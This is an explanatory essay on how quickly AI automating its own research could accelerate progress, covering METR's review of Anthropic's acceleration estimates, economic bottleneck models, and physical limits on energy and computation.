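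Anthropic's own polls gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express, employees using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

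Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, overall progress could speed up much less. Suppose salaries are a third of research spending and computing is the rest, and that research effort follows the same kind of formula as output in Hanson's economy, with labour raised to the power ⅓. Twelve times as much labour then gives only 2.3 times as much research effort. If half of the growth in capability comes from better algorithms and half from more computing for training, overall progress speeds up by a factor of at most 1.65. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but a very large personal speed-up can easily produce an overall one below 2.

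The word "productivity" also leaves unclear what people are comparing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a strict test for a fourfold increase. The company would have to be just as happy without its AI tools if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to pass this test. An employee answering a quick poll is probably comparing something narrower, such as how long a familiar programming task takes with and without AI.

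Counting code avoids relying on people's perceptions, but it doesn't measure the code's quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, even allowing for the parts of their job that aren't coding. His argument assumes that the code is as concise, and each line as useful, as before. AI may well write longer programs than people do, which would make this assumption false. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

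### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's figure of about 2 is for well-specified tasks, where a person or a program can check the answer. AI tends to improve fastest at these tasks because developers can use the checks to train it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities alone can keep the feedback loop running, so AI could rapidly get better at making AI more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere rose at the old pace.

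The same problem can arise within AI research. If AI can improve only one of two parts of training that each take half of the computing, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient, by the reasoning of Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room to improve. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then slows, unless AI also learns to improve the parts that limit progress.

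It isn't clear which way this biases METR's estimate. The index's focus on tasks that are easy to check could exaggerate the acceleration, but METR also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would suggest the opposite.

Revenue is a rough measure of broad capability, because customers pay for what they find useful. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold,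 their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold to 6.6-fold over three years, although neither company has accelerated. Revenue would be better evidence of acceleration if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after it made up most of the total.

Revenue also pays for more chips, the chips make models more capable, and more capable models bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already running within AI companies. It is slower than the software loop because the chips have to be made, but it could keep capabilities accelerating even if the software loop stayed below its threshold.

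### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redacted material concerned possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers cannot assess the evidence themselves, so they have to trust the judgement of METR, which is funded by donations.

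Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risks that concern METR. This is a real difficulty, though secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

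Companies' own figures need outside checks. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. By that figure, the public statement was literally true but misleading. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

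The difference mattered because Anthropic has set itself thresholds for how far AI may speed up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests were beginning to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered further improvement and so could not settle such questions.

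Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most capable of research to themselves. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Ten cited the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. Ten pointed out, however, that companies need revenue and so have to release products.

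Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in their study, and 25 agreed. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who know more about current systems but also have more reason to believe in their own work. The sample is small, and because most of those invited did not take part, it probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously.

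Measuring the pace from outside also takes time. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic therefore finished training about two models between the evaluators' arrival and the publication of METR's findings.

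## What would slow growth long before physical limits?

Some steps in research would take a society of emulations as long as they take people, but in the growth equation all of research speeds up together. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 days, and 10 per cent of this time goes on steps that nobody can speed up. If faster minds do everything else 1,000 times as fast, the project takes 100 days for the fixed steps and 0.9 days for the rest, so the whole project runs only 9.9 times as fast.

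This is Amdahl's law again, applied to faster minds instead of larger groups. Making the minds a million times faster would barely help, because the fixed steps already take up 99 per cent of the time. Halving the fixed steps would nearly double the overall pace. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, so such a bottleneck can prevent an explosion and still leave people little time to respond.

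### Inputs that can't replace one another

Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, the scarce input holds back the whole. When a share *s* of the work stays at its old pace and the rest speeds up *N*-fold, the overall gain is

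(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows this gain when *s* is 10 per cent. The fixed-share example, in which nothing can replace the slow steps and the times add up, corresponds to σ = 0.5.

| σ | Gain if the other 90% speeds up 1,000-fold | Gain if the other 90% becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 219 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 501 | no limit |

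The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the usual example. Food has become so cheap to produce that it takes up little of a rich country's income, while services, where productivity rises more slowly, take up more. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

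Economists have modeled an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so it gets ever closer to full automation. In this model, growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because whatever the machines make becomes cheap. They argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

Using American data, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving existing machines would have done little, because the tasks still done by people would have held back output. If automation continues in its historical pattern, they project economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates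 as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks became automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the anonymous blogger Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

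The historical pattern is probably a poorer guide to emulations because, as Hanson points out, they would take over many tasks at once. The tasks left to slow an emulation economy would be mostly physical.

Bottlenecks may also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to one essential link can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software might do little for economic growth but still let someone hack the financial system.

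### Why loops need time

The time each improvement loop takes, from an AI system to its successor, can also limit growth. Ord calls this the generation time. The growth equation leaves it out because it assumes that technology improves continuously and that each tiny gain is useful immediately.

Ord compares the feedback loop in AI research to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. That delay hardly matters, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

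If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains. Ord shows that growth in such a loop is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
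- The gains add up to more than any fixed level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level passes 10^600 on the fourth trip, after two years and one month, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the total time for the trips, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit. Now suppose the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/*n* to the level. After a hundred years the level has risen by only about 500, but it reaches infinity seven months later.

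### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff worked out the schedule that Yudkowsky later popularized, in which machines do the research and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, 45 in total, and all the rest fit into the next three months.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months. The first four loops are unchanged, and every later one takes three months.

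| Loops completed | Level (start = 1) | Month reached with no floor | Month reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | two minutes before month 48 | 93 |
| infinitely many | infinity | 48 | never |

The level no longer reaches infinity, and from month 45 it grows 16-fold a year. Any floor above zero on the doubling time prevents the infinity, but a lower floor makes growth much harder to keep up with. With a floor of one month, growth would settle at Hanson's pace of one doubling a month.

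Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases like these. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, the generation time (how long each loop of improvement takes) falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as the room for improvement runs out. This assumes that each loop multiplies the level by about the same factor. If each loop only added a fixed amount, growth after the floor would be linear.

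The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. But the model itself stays the same, so Ord expects such gains to run out quickly. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce gains. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips, would take decades to develop.

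Training runs can now last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers might reduce this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

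Emulations wouldn't need training runs, so engineers could run existing emulations on faster simulation software as soon as they had checked that the emulations still behaved like the same people. This could make the software loop shorter for emulations than for present AI, but any loop that needed new chips would still depend on factories.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs computing power to test ideas. If extra researchers can't easily make up for limited computing power, a large number of artificial researchers would mostly wait to run experiments.

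Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for these two inputs. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

Their first model counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which means the inputs can easily replace each other. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives σ = −0.10, an impossible value that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

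The answer changes what it would take for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The table's middle row uses the estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of the cost of developing a model.

| Researchers and computing are | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| easy to substitute (σ above 1) | returns to research, r, above 1 |
| in between (σ = 1) | r above 3 |
| hard to substitute (σ below 1) | ideas get easier to find as technology improves |

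Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. The middle condition is also demanding. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck, but it would slow down if σ = 1.

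The data can't settle which model is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, the error could badly distort the second model, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

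The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The number of fixed-size experiments could grow at that rate, but the number of experiments at the largest scale can grow only if the stock of chips grows faster than the size of the training runs. This constraint would ease if researchers learned to use small models to predict how large ones behave. Chan and colleagues note that some such predictions already work, but that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

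METR's finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop Anthropic's progress within a year doesn't settle this either, because Anthropic can still buy more chips.

Brain emulation research might largely avoid the problem, because a human brain stays the same size while the largest AI models keep growing. Testing a faster way to simulate a brain would take about as much hardware as running one more emulated researcher, and each efficiency improvement would reduce the hardware needed for both.

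### Tasks only humans can do

Tasks that only humans can do limit research less than steps that nobody can speed up, because more people can move to those tasks. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research tasks at almost no cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If the people who did those tasks stay idle, research speeds up at most 10-fold. If they all move to the remaining 10 per cent, ten times as many people work on it, and the limit rises to 100-fold.

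*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines how fast the human share of research tasks would have to shrink for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In its model, AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks left to humans increasingly limit progress. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads the same number of artificial researchers over more tasks. The returns to each, defined much like r, must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

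Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing.

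| Type of improvement | Estimated returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In 49 per cent of his simulations, both were above 1, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. This suggests that slow growth in how much research each chip can do is a more likely obstacle than the tasks that only humans can do.

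There are two reasons to doubt that result. First, the method assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, so it leaves out short tasks that AI can't do, such as judging which question is worth asking. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Second, the method implies that the human share of the work should fall by nearly two-thirds in five months. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, which means the rest fell by only about a quarter. The two measures differ, since companies may be slow to hand over work that AI can already do, but the gap between the two falls is large.

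The efficiency estimate is also sensitive to how research effort is measured. Tadepalli uses the number of staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, and leaves out computing for experiments and training. If total research effort tripled each year, as the figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the efficiency returns would fall to about 0.84, and progress would slow.

If emulations were faithful copies, there would be few tasks that only humans could do. But emulations could still lack skills that their originals did not have, and training a new kind of expert would take at least as long as an emulation needed to learn.

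### Experiments in the physical world

Thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster. A cell culture that takes a week would feel like 19 years to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. People or robots could increase the number of experiments as fast as they could build and staff laboratories, but shortening each experiment would be much harder.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by choosing a hypothesis and testing it. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but its tests take just as long. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical field and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one.

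The more useful result is a limit on how much intelligence helps. An agent that always chooses well can be at most ten times as fast as one that chooses well a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The advantage is much smaller when most hypotheses are worth testing. Luuk's agents test one hypothesis at a time, but a thousand copies of an emulation could test a thousand at once, so his limit applies best when each result determines the next experiment. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a better mind might find a quicker test.

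Slow experiments limit some kinds of AI progress more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test software changes quickly, and that models learn mathematics and coding by attempting problems and checking the answers. Progress in biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback. Chan and colleagues also warn that slow physical steps can favour attackers. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and its vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

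For brain emulation, this bottleneck matters most before the first emulation exists. Researchers still have to record living neurons to learn how wiring determines behaviour, and faster computers don't help much with that. AI could help them choose which recordings to make and learn more from each one.

### Chip factories, energy and robots

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. The present 3.3-fold annual growth in AI chips isn't a measure of how fast a chip industry could copy itself, because companies can also get more AI chips by outbidding other customers for capacity at existing factories. Once no such capacity is left, the stock of AI chips can grow only as fast as new factories open and each factory's output improves.

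Energy could become a limit soon after. Suppose that AI used 1 per cent of the world's electricity, that the number of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and that each chip kept using the same power. AI would need all the world's electricity in just under four years. More efficient chips would delay this, but once AI reached that limit, the number of chips could grow only as fast as the power supply and the chips' efficiency allowed.

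A power supply can also provide the energy for its own expansion. If a solar panel took one year to generate the energy needed to make another, and all of its output went into new panels, the supply would double about every eight months. If only a quarter did, doubling would take nearly three years. Both figures leave out the time needed to get land and permits and to build power lines and factories, which would slow growth long before the supply reached the physical limits on energy.

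Robots that build robots face the same problem with parts. Suppose the robots could double in number every month, but each one needs a chip from plants that take two years to double their output. If the plants could initially supply 1,000 times as many chips as the first robots need, the robots could keep doubling every month for just over ten months. After that, their numbers would double only every two years, unless they also learned to build chip plants faster. A slow input may therefore have no visible effect while the growing industry is small and can draw on spare capacity elsewhere.

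The main dispute about Hanson's monthly doubling is whether bottlenecks would prevent it. Jones and Tonetti's reasoning implies that the parts slowest to make would limit growth, however quickly factories can produce their own mass. But Chan and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson and others which finds that automating both hardware and software research quickly enough could cause explosive growth despite bottlenecks. That result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues say data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

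## Where would physics stop growth?

Better methods might overcome today's bottlenecks, but no method could draw more power from the Sun than it gives off, or send a signal faster than light. Such limits are far above present technology. How soon growth would reach them depends mostly on its doubling time.

### The Sun's output

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre. Multiplying this by the area of a sphere of that radius gives the Sun's whole output:

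4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)² × 1,360 W/m² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts

The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), puts world energy use at 18 terawatts. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. Starting from 20 terawatts also gives about 44 doublings.

Energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. Murphy uses 2.3 per cent because it gives a round tenfold increase per century, or one doubling every 30 years. The table compares this pace with Hanson's rate of one doubling a month.

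| Energy use reaches | Watts | Doublings from today | One doubling every 30 years | One doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of solar panels on all land | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 9 | 260 years | 9 months |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 400 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 1,330 years | 3 years 8 months |
| Output of 100 billion suns, roughly the Milky Way | 3.8 × 10³⁷ | 81 | 2,400 years | under 7 years |

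The first row comes from *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math. The post assumes that the Earth absorbs 70 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, land covers 28 per cent of the globe, and panels turn 20 per cent of the light into power.

The last row is impossible at either pace, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. In the monthly column, energy use would match the Sun's output before a signal sent at the start reached the nearest other star, a little over four light-years away. That pace is also hard to believe because somebody would have to build collectors for half of the Sun's output in the last month alone. But even at one doubling every ten months, energy use would reach the Sun's output in 37 years.

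### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy uses this to calculate how warm the Earth would have to be to radiate as much as it takes in:

T = ((S + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvin, and S is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of its cross-section. p is human energy use divided by the area of that cross-section, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 33 degrees roughly account for greenhouse gases.

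At present p is about 0.14, which warms the Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. According to the formula, seven doublings of energy use would add about 1 degree, ten would add about 9, and fourteen would take the surface past the boiling point of water. Murphy finds that this would happen in just over 400 years at 2.3 per cent growth a year. At one doubling a month, it would take 14 months. He uses the calculation to argue that present growth can't continue, and thinks energy use is more likely to peak and decline, possibly within decades.

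The formula counts all energy as new heat. That is right for nuclear power, fossil fuels and sunlight beamed down from space, but solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. An economy that relied on them could therefore reach the first row of the table without much extra heating. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technological species on other Earth-like planets, whose energy use could make their planets less habitable if it kept growing exponentially.

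Waste heat limits people more than machines, since computers can work at temperatures that would kill crops. An emulation economy might keep growing on an Earth too hot for humans unless someone could stop it or move it into space.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Computing also has a minimum energy cost, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

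E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The cost arises because information that leaves a computer's memory can't simply vanish. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that one calculation of the kind AI chips perform erases about ten bits. A computer at Landauer's limit could then do about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. The best chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 22 doublings. According to the same note, present chipmaking methods might achieve a 200-fold improvement, or fewer than eight doublings.

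A human brain runs on about 20 watts. How close its efficiency comes to Landauer's limit depends on how many calculations it performs per second, which nobody knows. If it performs 10¹⁵, the lowest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, it does about five times as many calculations per joule as today's chips and about 600,000 times fewer than the limit allows. If it performs 10¹⁸, it does 5,000 times as many per joule as the chips and only about 600 times fewer than the limit allows.

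The brain can't be doing 10²² calculations per second if each one erases ten bits, because its 20 watts could power fewer than a tenth of the erasures. Yet a simulation at the roadmap's electrical level needs that many, because it would have to calculate step by step what electric charges in a living neuron do on their own. Emulation therefore takes a lot of energy, as the table shows for one mind running at normal human speed.

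| What the simulation tracks | Calculations per second | Power with today's chips | Power at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 100 watts | 0.00003 watts |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 100 kilowatts | 0.03 watts |
| Electrical state of each small piece of each neuron | 10²² | 1 gigawatt | 300 watts |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 terawatt | 300 kilowatts |

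These figures leave out memory and cooling. If brains are emulated at the electrical level, the world's current energy use would power about 18,000 emulations on today's chips and about 50 billion at the physical limit. Running an emulation 1,000 times faster would take 1,000 times as much power. Hanson's economy of billions of cheap workers therefore needs either much better chips or brains that can be emulated at a coarse level of detail.

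### Getting below the limit

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer in deep space at 3 kelvin could erase bits with a hundredth of the energy it would need at room temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth wouldn't help, because pumping the heat out would use at least as much energy as the cold saved. In space the computer would need enormous radiators, since very cold surfaces radiate very little heat.

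A cleverer way is to avoid erasing anything. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a step such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 need not release heat, because it can be run backwards and so loses no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that computers could do every computation in reversible steps. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, which waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so some heat is unavoidable in practice.

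Reversible computers also waste less energy when they run slowly. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post on his blog aleph.se, Anders Sandberg calculates that running at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold. The same power could then run a thousand times as much hardware and do about thirty times as much computing. This qualifies Hanson's claim that running one emulation a thousand times faster costs about the same as running a thousand at human speed. If reversible computers became common and energy were the scarce input, many slow minds would be cheaper than a few fast ones.

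### A kilogram of matter

Lloyd also looked for limits that would apply to any computer, whatever its design. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most

2E / πħ operations per second.

If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E = mc² would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the computer's maximum speed would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change this maximum. The limit on memory depends on how many states the matter can be in, and Lloyd estimates about 2 × 10³¹ bits for a kilogram of matter in one litre.

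Nobody could use such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at about 590 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. The later paper *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit by a further factor of a thousand for work split among many processors and a billion for work done in sequence.

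Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit and changed at the rate that ordinary forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the computer would do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A machine that does 10¹⁵ today would need 83 doublings to get there. The limit for the exploding version is fifty billion times higher, but reaching it would take only 36 more doublings.

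### Why a very large mind is slow

With enough matter and energy, one could build a single enormous mind. Enthusiasts call a planet-sized computer a "Jupiter brain". In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) works out the limits on one: how densely its parts can be packed, how fast they switch, how long signals take to cross it, and how it gets energy and loses heat.

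Signal delays matter most for a mind that has to act as a unit. In a human brain, messages between distant areas take up to about a tenth of a second, and neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so distant parts stay roughly in step. Sandberg's blog post applies this to larger systems. If light must cross a computer of radius R within one processing step of length t, R can be at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light.

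| Length of one step | Steps per second | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond, as in a present chip | 1 billion | 15 centimetres |
| 10 microseconds, as in neurons sped up 1,000-fold | 100,000 | 1.5 kilometres |
| 0.04 seconds | 25 | 6,000 kilometres, about the Earth's |

A planet-sized mind that kept all its parts synchronised would therefore think no faster than a human, though it could consider vastly more at once. Designers could build it from small, fast units that exchange messages slowly, but it would then be a society of minds, with the same delays as any minds linked over long distances. Links between processors would also take up space. In one of Sandberg's examples, a diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in size, they fill more than 99.9 per cent of the volume.

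Heat is as serious a problem as delay. The computer produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If it produces P watts per cubic metre and its maximum surface temperature is T, its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Molecular materials melt above about 3,600 kelvin. At that temperature, a computer with the power density of today's processors could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres, and one with a brain's power density could reach 2 kilometres. Pumping coolant through the interior helps, but the pipes take up room, which lengthens the delays. Weight also limits size. According to Sandberg, a solid diamond body more than about 9,760 kilometres in radius would crush its own core.

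Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be very hard to build and asteroid-sized ones far easier. Physical limits therefore make many separate minds more practical than one when speed matters. This doesn't by itself prevent a central authority, since the separate minds could all obey the same instructions.

### How much room does AI have?

Forethought uses limits like these to estimate how far AI could improve. In a rough note published for feedback, it measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips.

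| Source of improvement | Room to improve | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold | 40 |
| Chip efficiency | 10⁶-fold | 20 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10⁵-fold | 17 |
| More chips, using all of the Sun's output | a further 10⁹-fold | 30 |

The improvements in the four rows multiply to a factor of 10³², or about 106 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take just under nine years.

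The software figure is the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human learns everything in a lifetime with about 10²⁴ calculations, and assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If the calculations are equally useful, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently than the model. Forethought then multiplies this by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, based mostly on judgement, for possible improvements on humans, who spend little of their time on focused study and whose brains evolved without deliberate design. The result is a range of nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with twelve in the middle.

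The energy figure for Earth looks high. It assumes that solar power could provide 3,000 times what the economy now captures. If present use is 18 terawatts, as Murphy puts it, that would take almost a third of all the sunlight reaching the planet. Panels on all the land would supply only about 400 times present use. Correcting this would remove about three doublings, which hardly matters when more than a hundred remain.

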